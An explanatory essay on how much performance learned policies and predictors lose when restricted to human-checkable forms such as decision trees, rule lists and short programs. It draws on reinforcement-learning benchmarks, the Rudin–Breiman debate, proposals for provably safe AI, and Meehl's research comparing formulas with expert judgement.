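# How much capability is lost by forcing learned policies into human-checkable forms

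## What a checkable policy is and how its loss is measured

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. A thermostat has a simple one that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above. The policies that play video games or control simulated robots well today are mostly produced by machine learning, and most of those are neural networks, which turn observations into actions through long chains of multiplication and addition. Training sets the coefficients, which may number in the thousands or billions. Nobody can read such a policy and know what it will do in every situation.

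One response is to require that the policy take a form people can inspect in full, such as a points table, a small decision tree or a short program. This rules out most of the policies that training could otherwise produce, possibly including the best ones, and people have long disagreed about how much performance is lost. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people want readable models because training maximises a number that leaves out some of what they care about. An employer, for example, wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and lawful, but only productivity is easy to score.

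### States, rewards and sequences of decisions

The standard model of a system that acts over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state, which fully describes its situation. The policy picks an action, the action brings a reward (a positive or negative number, or zero), and the system moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The horizon is the number of decisions in one run.

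Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, write the performance of a policy π as the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, π(s₀)) + γ R(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ² R(s₂, π(s₂)) + … ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, π(s₀) is the action the policy takes there, and R is the reward. When γ is 0.99, a common choice, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

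One-off prediction is much simpler than control. A model that estimates whether a borrower will repay, for example, gives an answer that does not affect the next case it sees. The same mathematics covers prediction as a special case in which the next state does not depend on the action. In control, the policy's actions affect which states it meets next, and the best action now depends on what the policy will do later. Methods that find the best possible decision tree for prediction assume a fixed set of independent examples. That assumption fails in control, so Vos and Verwer (2023) had to build a different method in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*.

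### A complete example

MountainCar is a standard practice task in which a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The rules come from the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Mountain Car*. The state consists of the car's position p (from −1.2 to 0.6, with the flag at 0.5) and its velocity v (from −0.07 to 0.07, negative meaning leftward). At each step the car can push left, coast, or push right. Each step subtracts one point, so a faster climb scores higher, and the run stops after 200 steps if the car has not arrived. One push changes the velocity by 0.001, while the slope can change it by as much as 0.0025. The engine is therefore too weak to drive straight up, and the car has to back away from the flag to gather speed.

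Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a whole policy for this task. It comes from a large benchmark of policies that they made by distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate a stronger one, here a neural network. The policy computes three weighted sums and takes the action whose sum is largest:

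```
left  =  0.969 p − 30.830 v + 0.575
coast = −0.205 p + 22.592 v − 0.630
right = −0.763 p +  8.237 v + 0.054
```

Suppose the car stands still at p = −0.5. The sum for left is 0.969 × (−0.5) + 0.575, or about 0.09. Coast comes to −0.53 and right to 0.44, so the car pushes right. If the car later rolls backwards through the same spot at v = −0.02, left rises to 0.71, coast falls to −0.98 and right drops to 0.27, so the car pushes left. The rule mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already rolling.

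The entire policy consists of nine numbers, and a patient reader can work out more of its behavior from them. For instance, at p = 0 the car stops pushing and coasts once its rightward velocity passes about 0.048. This looks like a small flaw, since continuing to push should get the car up the hill sooner. A reader can find it by hand, without running the simulator, though this doesn't show whether people find such faults in practice.

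### Checkable forms and what "checkable" means

The MountainCar controller is a linear map that computes one weighted sum per action and takes the action with the largest sum. A scoring rule is an older, similar form that adds up a few weighted facts about a case to give a single prediction, as credit scores do. Lipton cites the American company FICO, which fits its scores with a simple statistical formula, using facts such as debt ratio and the number of late payments, and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

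A decision tree replaces the sums with a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until it reaches a leaf that names the action. In a small example from Kohler, Akrour and Preux, the goal is the bottom right-hand cell of a two-by-two grid, and a tree with a single test solves it perfectly: in the left column move right, otherwise move down. A short program is the most general of these forms, because it can combine tests and sums and may also contain loops.

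Taking one of these forms does not by itself make a policy checkable, and people use "checkable" in at least three senses. A person may be able to reproduce one decision by hand, read the whole policy, or state a property that a proof tool then verifies.

The difference between reproducing a decision and reading the policy comes from Lipton, who uses the term simulatability for how easily a person can work through a model's calculation. This can be judged by the size of the whole model or by the work needed for one output. For a tree, the two can differ greatly. A full tree of depth ten contains 1,023 tests, but any one decision passes through only ten of them. A small neural network for MountainCar with four internal units has only 27 coefficients, and one decision takes twenty multiplications plus some additions. The tree is quicker to follow for a single case, but the network is far shorter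 to write down, although knowing its coefficients is not the same as understanding how they combine. This fits Lipton's remark that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

Kohler and colleagues measured the two senses by rewriting every policy as plain step-by-step code, then recording the time it took to compute one action and the size of the code in bytes. Trees were more readable than networks when measured by time, but some networks were more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) combines the two senses. It defines a simulatable model as one that a person can both inspect at once and calculate with, and limits the depth of its trees accordingly. This limit is sensible because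 a small enough tree satisfies both senses.

A policy's size matters at least as much as its form when a person has to check it. For steering a robot through a five-by-five-by-five grid, Vos and Verwer compared a tree that exactly copies an optimal policy with the best tree they could find under a size limit. The copy needed 68 tests and the limited tree needed 7, but they performed equally well. Even a short formula can be hard to calculate by hand. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a worksheet for computing by hand the output of a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The worksheet was "exceptionally complicated", even though the controller was a network with no hidden layer, which is little more than a set of weighted sums.

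Proof is a different way to check a policy. A person specifies a range of states and an action that would be dangerous there, and a solver searches that range for a state where the policy takes that action. If the solver shows that none exists, the policy is safe in that respect. Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether a policy for a simulated moon lander would ever thrust downwards close to the ground.

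One can prove by hand that the MountainCar policy's first action is always a push to the right. The car always starts at rest (v = 0), with its position p between −0.6 and −0.4. When v is zero, the sum for right exceeds the sum for left by −1.732p − 0.521, which is positive whenever p is below about −0.30. The sum for right also exceeds the sum for coast at every position on the track.

Someone who relies on a proof has to understand the property but doesn't have to read the policy, so a neural network can also be checkable in this sense. In the benchmark, however, the time to verify small networks grew exponentially as they became less readable by either measure. A proof also covers only the properties that someone specified, and Kohler and colleagues call designing queries that cover every risk an open problem.

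### Splitting the loss

The loss from a checkable form is the performance of the best available unrestricted policy minus that of the checkable policy actually found, on the same task. "Unrestricted" means that nobody has limited the policy's form; today it is usually a neural network. Write J* for the unrestricted policy's score, J_form for the score of the best policy that the checkable form can express, and J_found for the score of the policy that training delivered. Then

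loss = J* − J_found = (J* − J_form) + (J_form − J_found)

The gap J* − J_form is the representation loss. Only a bigger or different form can reduce it, however good the training is. The gap J_form − J_found is the search loss, which arises when training misses the best policy of that form. Better algorithms or more computing time can reduce it without making the policy less readable.

The idea is old in statistics. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, divides a predictor's excess error into approximation error (the chosen family of functions does not contain the ideal one), estimation error (the training examples are a finite sample) and optimisation error (the algorithm stops short of the best fit). Representation loss corresponds to approximation error, and search loss covers the other two.

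Real numbers for the split are scarce, because someone has to know J_form. Vos and Verwer could compute it for small tasks. They wrote the search for the best tree of a given size as an optimisation problem whose solver can prove that no better tree exists. They put scores on a scale where 0 is a policy that acts at random and 1 is the unrestricted optimum, so that tasks with different rewards become comparable. One task was Frozenlake, a walk across a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes in it. The best tree with three levels of tests scores 0.96. VIPER, a widely used method that trains a tree to imitate a stronger policy, produced a tree of the same depth that scores 0.67. So:

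loss = 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 = 0.04 (representation) + 0.29 (search)

The imitation-trained tree lost a third of the performance on this task, and nearly nine-tenths of that loss came from the training method. Someone who had only that tree would have attributed the whole loss to readability. On another task, where the right action depends on two features jointly, the imitation-trained tree scored 0.34 and the best tree scored 1.00, so the whole loss was search loss.

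The four-cell grid shows how imitation can go wrong even when the form is adequate. Every action is equally good at the goal, so an optimal policy may move left there. That policy uses three actions (right, down and left), but a tree with one test has only two leaves, so it cannot copy the policy exactly. An imitation method may keep the pointless "left" and drop the "down" that the upper right-hand cell needs, as Kohler, Akrour and Preux found in their experiments.

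In practice, the split can't always be measured exactly, because the solver proved its tree optimal within two hours on only 7 of 13 tasks. For tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the solver's tree had reached 0.43 when time ran out, while the imitation-trained tree scored 0.80, so the representation loss is known only to be at most 0.20. On larger tasks J* is also uncertain, since it comes from a trained network that may fall short of the optimum. The measured loss can then be negative, which shows that the network was suboptimal, not that restricting the policy's form raised the best achievable score.

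### Readable inputs and the choice of comparison

The MountainCar policy is readable partly because its inputs, position and velocity, are familiar quantities. A tree that tests the brightness of pixel 4,017 would be useless to a reader, however small it was. When a task supplies only camera images, someone must first turn them into named quantities, and that step can cause a further loss of performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes how extracting too much adds noise and compressing too far can discard details the task needs.

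In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built policies for nine Atari video games from objects (player, ball, enemy) and relations between them, such as distance and speed. They read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory and wrote the functions for the relations by hand. When they removed the relations, their tree policies got worse on six of the nine games, while the neural versions got worse on only one. Unlike a neural network, a tree that tests one number at a time cannot recompute a distance internally. Some of a small tree's performance is therefore due to the people who chose its inputs.

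What happens when a system must learn to find the objects itself is visible in a follow-up by Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*. They distilled networks into sets of if-then rules. These are their average scores in the game Boxing, where the maximum is 100, for the configuration that gave the best rule set:

| Inputs | Neural network | Rule set |
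|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 90.3 | none |
| Objects from the game's memory | 93.0 | 91.2 |
| Objects from a learned detector | 65.0 | 51.8 |

With correct objects, replacing the network with rules loses about 2 points. With the learned detector, the network itself loses 28 points, and replacing it with rules loses another 13. These are averages over only five runs of the game, so the small gaps mean little, but the large ones are hard to attribute to chance. In Pong, the best rule set scored almost as well with the detector as with correct objects (14.4 against 15.0), but three other configurations with the same detector scored below zero. Grandien and colleagues also concede that their rule sets are too long and too prone to contradiction to be really readable, so even after these losses, a person could not check the policy in full.

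In the same experiment, the human score in Boxing is 4.3. The rule set with learned objects scores twelve times that, but still falls 38.5 points short of the network that works from raw images. Comparing results across studies can therefore mislead if some measure policies against a human expert and others against the unrestricted model. Which comparison matters depends on what would otherwise do the job. A rule set that replaces a person and outperforms them is a gain even if a network would score higher, but the human score is irrelevant if the rule set replaces a network. Published benchmarks do not always separate the two comparisons. Kohler and colleagues count an Atari game as "solved" when a policy reaches the network's score or the human's, whichever is lower, so a policy can solve a game by their standard and still score well below the network.

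## Three views of what is lost

Researchers disagree about how large the loss is and where it comes from. Some think it is close to zero on most problems where people want a readable model. Others expect a large representation loss that grows as computers get faster. A third group thinks nearly all of the loss is search loss, meaning that checkable policies as capable as neural networks exist but are hard to find.

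### Little is lost

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be readable. By "black box" she means a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. She argues that neural networks and large collections of trees usually do no better than a short list of if-then rules or a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) when the data is structured, has meaningful features and is properly prepared. Such data comes in tables whose columns hold quantities familiar to people in the field, such as age or number of past arrests. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, but she thinks some kinds of readability are possible there too without losing accuracy.

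Rudin criticises a chart that DARPA, the US military's research agency, used to announce a programme on explainable AI. The chart plots several kinds of model by accuracy and explainability, and accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart isn't based on data and its axes have no units. It is also unclear which algorithms would produce such a curve. Comparing a 2018 neural network with CART, a method for building decision trees that dates from 1984, would be a poor guide to how good a tree can be. Deleting parts of a complex model until it gets worse will always produce a trade-off, but nobody builds a readable model that way.

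She also objects that the chart seems to assume a fixed dataset. In practice people notice something odd in a first model, correct the data and try again. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including typed repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. But by reading the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting these improved performance significantly. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that the power company's engineers could comment on the readable models, and that their comments helped the team refine the problem itself.

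If this is typical, the loss measured on a fixed dataset is an overestimate, and requiring a readable model can raise accuracy. But the evidence is one project, described by a participant, and no second team tried to clean the same data with a black box. A team could also get both benefits by cleaning the data with a readable model, then training a network on the cleaned data and deploying that. Rudin would expect the network to be no more accurate on noisy problems like this one, so the argument from debugging depends on her claim about accuracy.

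Rudin's main example from criminal justice is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), an early version of the same paper, compares it with a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years only for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list and COMPAS made similar proportions of each kind of error, although COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each person. Using so many facts is itself a weakness, because if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

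The three rules match the accuracy of COMPAS, which uses a long questionnaire, but this doesn't tell us whether they match the best unrestricted model. COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Rudin says that experts designed it without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could read the model if the company published it. To compare readable models with standard machine learning, she relies on other studies, which found the two about equally accurate at predicting new arrests.

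The three rules come from an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data, and proved it was the best, in under a minute. Older methods add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 where five would do. Rudin notes that when such a method produces a poor model, it is hard to tell whether the loss comes from the representation or the search. She concedes that readable models take more computing and expert time to build, but considers this a small burden compared with the consequences of a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.

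Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. The rule sacrifices no accuracy because it applies only when the two perform equally. But someone has to find the readable model first, and a company that sells a black box has little reason to look hard. Rudin also offers a weaker rule, under which organisations that introduce black boxes must report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, which would at least force them to try those methods. She warns that if governments applied the stronger rule too broadly, it could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that a high-stakes decision ever really requires a black box. Rudin's ban does not settle what to do when the readable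 model is slightly worse, which is when the size of the loss matters.

In 2025 Rudin revised the scope of her claim, arguing that it depends on whether the problem is noisy. In a noisy problem, identical inputs can lead to different outcomes, so two defendants with the same age and record may behave differently. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, which she counts as problems without noise, meaning that the input determines the answer. A photograph, for example, either contains a chair or doesn't. On noisy problems she thinks complex models can't outperform simple ones, because so many different models perform about equally well that some of them are likely to be simple.

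### An optimal tree for every maze

These examples are all one-off predictions. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) extends the argument to sequential control. Its maze is a grid with d dimensions and k box-shaped obstacles whose sides run parallel to the axes. A robot moves one cell at a time along one axis and loses one point per move until it reaches the goal. The paper proves that every such maze has a decision tree that takes a shortest route from every starting point, and that the tree's depth grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log k + 2^d. Each test in the tree compares a weighted sum of the robot's coordinates with a threshold.

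The construction is easiest to see in two dimensions. It extends every side of every obstacle into a line across the plane and adds two more lines through the goal. The lines cut the plane into rectangles, each either entirely free or entirely blocked. The main step of the proof shows that some shortest route always leaves a rectangle at one of its corners. Planning a route between corners is therefore enough, and a standard algorithm can compute the distance from each corner to the goal. The tree first finds the robot's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones, which takes a number of tests proportional to log k. It then picks the corner of that rectangle that gives the shortest total distance from the robot through the corner to the goal. The second term comes from comparing the corners, since a box in d dimensions has 2^d of them.

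For these mazes, the representation loss is zero, even if the robot has a fixed chance of failing to move at each step. But the result does not establish that the trees are interpretable, because Mansour and colleagues measure a tree's complexity by its depth alone and did not show such a tree to any readers. With 100 obstacles in the plane there can be 201 lines in each direction, so the construction needs about 16 tests to find the rectangle and 3 to choose a corner. Anyone could follow those 19 tests, but the lines create more than 40,000 rectangles and the tree needs a branch for nearly all of them, so nobody could read the whole tree. The last few tests also contain precomputed distances to the goal, which a reader could confirm only by solving the maze again. In ten dimensions, just choosing a corner takes 1,023 comparisons.

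The theorem therefore leaves open how much a tree loses if it must be small enough to read in full. Mansour and colleagues do not claim that their trees are the smallest possible, and they list other kinds of noise and settings beyond mazes as open problems. They acknowledge that nobody has found a readable policy for Go, chess or Atari games that matches the known unreadable ones, but add that one may exist.

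### Much is lost

Breiman (2001) gave the classic statement of the opposite view in *Statistical Modeling*, writing that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". He had helped create CART, one of the most readable models in use. In the 1970s he showed a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal cases. One split singled out a slow district, and as he left he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people there were dragging their feet. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

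The model he preferred was the random forest. It consists of 50 or 100 trees, each grown with some randomness, which then vote on the answer. He gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because nobody can untangle the votes of a hundred trees. He compared forests with single CART trees on ten datasets. These are the percentages of new cases that each got wrong on six of them:

| Task | Single tree | Forest |
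|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass types | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Satellite data | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |

The random forest had a lower error rate than a single decision tree on all ten data sets, and on five its error rate was less than half the tree's. Breiman concluded that the soundest approach is to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

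His figures partly support Rudin's later distinction. The gap between the forest and the single tree is smallest on diabetes, where even the forest is wrong a quarter of the time, and largest on digits and letters, where the right answer is rarely in doubt. The glass dataset fits less well. The forest gets 22 per cent wrong there, which suggests a noisy problem, yet it still beats the single tree by more than eight points. But the dataset has only 214 examples, so many of the errors may come from too little data rather than from chance in the outcome.

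Rudin replies that Breiman confused CART trees with decision trees in general. CART chooses one split at a time and then prunes, so it never optimises the whole tree, which a 1984 computer could hardly have done. The gaps in the table therefore include both search loss and representation loss. She thinks his other readable model, linear regression, was too crude because it makes predicted risk change linearly with age, whereas the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per variable, can represent that shape and still fit on a page. This is a good objection, but Rudin gives no new figures for Breiman's ten datasets, so it remains unclear how much of the gap a better small tree would close on the letters dataset, for example.

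Several statisticians answered Breiman in the same issue of the journal. Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, reported that a simple scorecard had slightly beaten a neural network at the company. Brad Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because it is easy to put less effort into tuning "the dull old standard". His warning also applies to Rudin's weaker rule, which would require the seller of a black box to report how well a competing readable model performs.

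David Cox questioned Breiman's test of a model, which was how well it predicts new cases drawn from the same source as its training data. People often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as the future course of an epidemic or the effect on cancer rates of using fewer medical X-rays. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. If he is right, Breiman's test may overstate what a readable model loses in use, at least when the model captures something of that process.

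*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to expect the loss to grow. Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that methods built on human knowledge help at first but then level off, and that general methods eventually overtake them because they improve with more computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while other researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other shapes.

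Sutton's argument extends naturally to readable policies, although he doesn't discuss them. He considers the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. If he is right, no short program can contain the knowledge a good policy requires. The loss is then mostly representation loss, and it grows over time because the unrestricted policy keeps improving while the short program's capacity is fixed.

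However, his evidence concerns how knowledge gets into a system. He compares hand-designed systems with learned ones, but never compares a learned system with the best readable policy for the same task. Someone who trains a network without built-in knowledge and then writes what it learned as a program has still followed his advice as far as his evidence supports it. His examples also hardly overlap with Rudin's. He draws on board games, speech and vision, which have little noise in her sense, while she draws on crime, credit and power failures. The evidence they give is therefore consistent with both being right.

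### The cost lies in finding the form

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose writing down what a network has learned. They want the most powerful AI systems that people deploy to be ordinary software with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated requirement. They expect no "performance hit", because in their view networks owe their power to the way they learn. A network is differentiable, meaning that its error changes smoothly with each coefficient, so training can calculate at every step which way to adjust each one. But changing one symbol in a program may break it completely, so a direct search for a program has to try a vast number of separate candidates. They argue that once training has finished, conventional software could carry out the same computation as the network.

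In their plan, people write the specification, which states what the software must and must not do. A network learns the task, and an AI system then turns what the network learned into a program with a proof that it meets the specification. A separate, very simple program checks the proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) puts the checker's length at 300 lines of code.

Nobody has to read the program, so it can be as long as the task requires, which greatly weakens Sutton's point about complexity. The claim of no performance loss therefore applies to software that can be checked by proof, and is no reason to think that a program short enough for a person to read would perform as well.

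Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to extract a trained network's knowledge. A capable AI system could write down what it knows, much as scientists have written equations for how objects fall. Or a second system could study the network's internal workings, which is called mechanistic interpretability. They concede that the first way may require a system with about the same general ability as a person, which some researchers think would come too late to help with safety.

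Their best worked example is addition. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, an earlier talk under the same title, outlined it, and Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, published the details. They trained a small network to add binary numbers. It read one pair of digits at a time and passed an internal state, a short list of numbers, from each step to the next. When they plotted 10,000 of these internal states, the points fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two binary digits, and these turned out to be the output digit and the carry. Treating each cluster as a pair of digits turned the network into a lookup table, and an automatic search found the shortest formulas that reproduced it. With x and y as the current pair of digits, they amount to:

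```
output    = 1 if an odd number of (carry, x, y) are 1, else 0
new carry = 1 if at least two of (carry, x, y) are 1, else 0
```

This is the method children learn at school. To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, the extracted program starts with the rightmost digits, 1 and 1, which give output 0 and carry 1. The next digits, 1 and 0, plus the carry again give output 0 and carry 1. The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the answer is 100, or 4. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing programs together with proofs, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. The network had only passed tests, so in this case the readable form lost no capability and came with a guarantee of correctness that the network lacked.

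The method worked less well elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues tried it on 62 small tasks and recovered a correct program for 32. They had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the other 30 were all failures of extraction. These included addition in bases 3 to 7, even though the representation loss there is zero and the program is nearly the same as for binary. Sometimes the clusters were slightly blurred, which put a few wrong entries in the lookup table and caused the search for a formula to fail. In other cases the network had stored a continuous quantity that did not form clusters.

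Many of the failures were narrow, and better methods may well fix them. The choice of tasks is a limitation that is harder to fix. Most tasks, like adding numbers or finding the largest so far, obviously have a short program. So the experiment tests whether researchers can find a short program when one exists, but it can't show whether one exists for driving a car or diagnosing a patient.

In the 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted. He says that cats can't write code, that people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, and that a more intelligent system should be able to write down a larger fraction. He also reports that AI systems are getting better at producing verified code. The comparison of cats and people makes the idea plausible, but it is weak evidence of a trend.

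Even if the conjecture is true, the loss could grow. Suppose that one network can turn 10 per cent of its knowledge into code, and that a later network knows ten times as much and can turn half of it into code. If the first network's knowledge counts as 1 unit, the knowledge in the extracted program rises from 0.1 units to 5, but the knowledge left out also rises, from 0.9 units to 5, so the program is further behind the best network than before. The effect on performance depends on how much the task needs the knowledge left out.

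Tegmark expects that most of the coefficients in a large language model store facts, and that researchers will learn to separate the facts from the much smaller set of algorithms. One could then keep the facts in a database and prove things about the algorithms alone. That might preserve performance, although a proof about how a program uses its facts doesn't show that the facts are true.

Others doubt that proofs can go that far. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who very much doubts that anyone could prove a general AI system would keep its original goal, except for an imaginary design that needs an infeasible amount of computing. Extraction avoids part of this problem because nobody has to prove anything about the network itself. But the same doubt applies if the program that replaces the network is almost as complicated.

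### The facts that would settle it

Much of the disagreement depends on how noisy the task is. If chance alone makes the best possible predictor wrong a quarter of the time, a complex model has little room to improve on a simple one. Rudin's position implies a loss near zero in that case, and Breiman's diabetes result is consistent with this. When the input fully determines the answer, Rudin's argument does not rule out a large loss.

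The loss also depends on whether errors accumulate, as they can in sequential control. A policy with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps completes the run without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. That may be harmless if the policy can recover, but disastrous if a single mistake ends the run. Rudin's and Breiman's comparisons can't show how much accumulated errors matter, because they concern single predictions. The maze theorem can't either, because its tree makes no mistakes.

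The loss may also arise because good readable policies exist but search has not found them. If so, better algorithms and more capable AI systems should keep reducing the loss while the form stays the same. If Sutton is right about complexity, short, readable policies will stop improving well before they match the best networks.

A readable policy is worth a loss in performance only if readers catch faults in it. The engineers in New York did, but they were experts who worked with the modellers over a long project. Under Tegmark's proposal, people would have to find faults in the specification instead, because a program can be proven to meet a mistaken specification.

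## Simple formulas against experts and optimal weights

The longest record of how well simple rules perform comes from psychology, where researchers have compared scoring rules with expert judgement since the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess published the earliest known comparison in 1928, using the records of 3,000 men on parole from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

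*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* also reproduces the results for two prison psychiatrists. When they predicted success on parole, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the count. They also labelled an unknown number of men "doubtful", while the count classified everyone. The count's accuracy depends on the cutoff used. For a cutoff of ten favourable facts, Recht gives its accuracy as 86 per cent when predicting success and 51 per cent when predicting failure.

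### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected studies like this in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared the accuracy of two ways to predict, from a fixed set of facts about a person, which of a few outcomes will follow. An expert can think the facts over, or a clerk can put them into a formula. The facts can include an expert's impressions, as long as someone can write them down, because the comparison is only about how to combine the facts.

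Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later reclassified the exception as a tie because its statistics had been inflated.

In one of the studies, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students at Minnesota from two numbers, their high-school rank and their score on an aptitude test. Counsellors predicted the same grades no more accurately, although they had both numbers, more test results, an eight-page form about each student's life and an interview. For men, the clerk's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual grades and the counsellors' had 0.35 (1 would be perfect and 0 useless). For women, the correlations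 were 0.70 and 0.69.

In another study, psychiatrists and a formula each predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The formula added up 30 ratings, using weights that the researcher had assigned by judgement. Some of the ratings were vague, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or "oral" character. Going by Grove and Meehl's figures, the formula put about 81 per cent of patients in the right one of five outcome categories, and the psychiatrists about 45 per cent. The hospital's own staff also rated the outcomes, which probably made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

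Meehl was cautious about this evidence in 1954. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. He knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and some of the formulas had been tested on the same people used to set their weights, which makes a formula look better than it is. But eight of the fifteen studies with several predictors used weights that someone had guessed or chosen by another crude method.

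### Later reviews

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) made a much larger review, which Grove and Meehl had summarised in advance. They searched for every study in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of both a person and a mechanical rule. The rules ranged from a cut-off on a single number to early pattern-recognition programs. They left out studies where the two methods judged different people, since one might have had easier cases. They also required the clinician to have at least as much information as the formula, and in most studies the clinician had more.

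This left 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. The reviewers converted all the results to a common scale and took the median difference in each study. They counted one method as clearly better only if the difference was at least 0.1 on that scale, roughly the gap between 50 and 60 per cent accuracy, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. By this standard, the formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the clinicians were clearly better in 8, and neither was clearly better in the other 64. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate, and they were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

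The eight studies in which clinicians beat the formulas had nothing obvious in common, although the reviewers had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better. Experience and years of training made little difference. Among the formulas, regression, which chooses the weights that best fit past cases, gave the best results, and plain sums of raw scores did less well.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 67 studies from 56 years of research. In their strictest sample, statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate than clinicians. Recht reports that 52 per cent of the 48 comparisons in that sample favoured the formula, 38 per cent were about even and 10 per cent favoured the clinician. The two reviews cover many of the same decades and must share some studies, so their findings are only partly independent. Medical diagnosis may be an exception, because the few studies comparing diagnostic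 rules with doctors' own judgement rarely found the rules better.

These reviews compare formulas with people, so they don't show how far a formula falls short of the best model someone could train on the same records.

### Why some formula should win

Recht argues that the terms of Meehl's contest almost guarantee the result. Take everyone whose recorded facts are identical. A predictor that uses only those facts has to give them all the same prediction, p. Suppose that a share q of them go on to reoffend, and that the penalty for each prediction is its squared distance from what happened (1 for reoffending, 0 for not). The average penalty in the group is then

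q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero when p equals q, so the best prediction is the group's past rate, provided the future resembles the past. An expert with the same facts can match that prediction but can't beat it. The second term is the noise in the outcome, which nobody can remove without learning more about the people.

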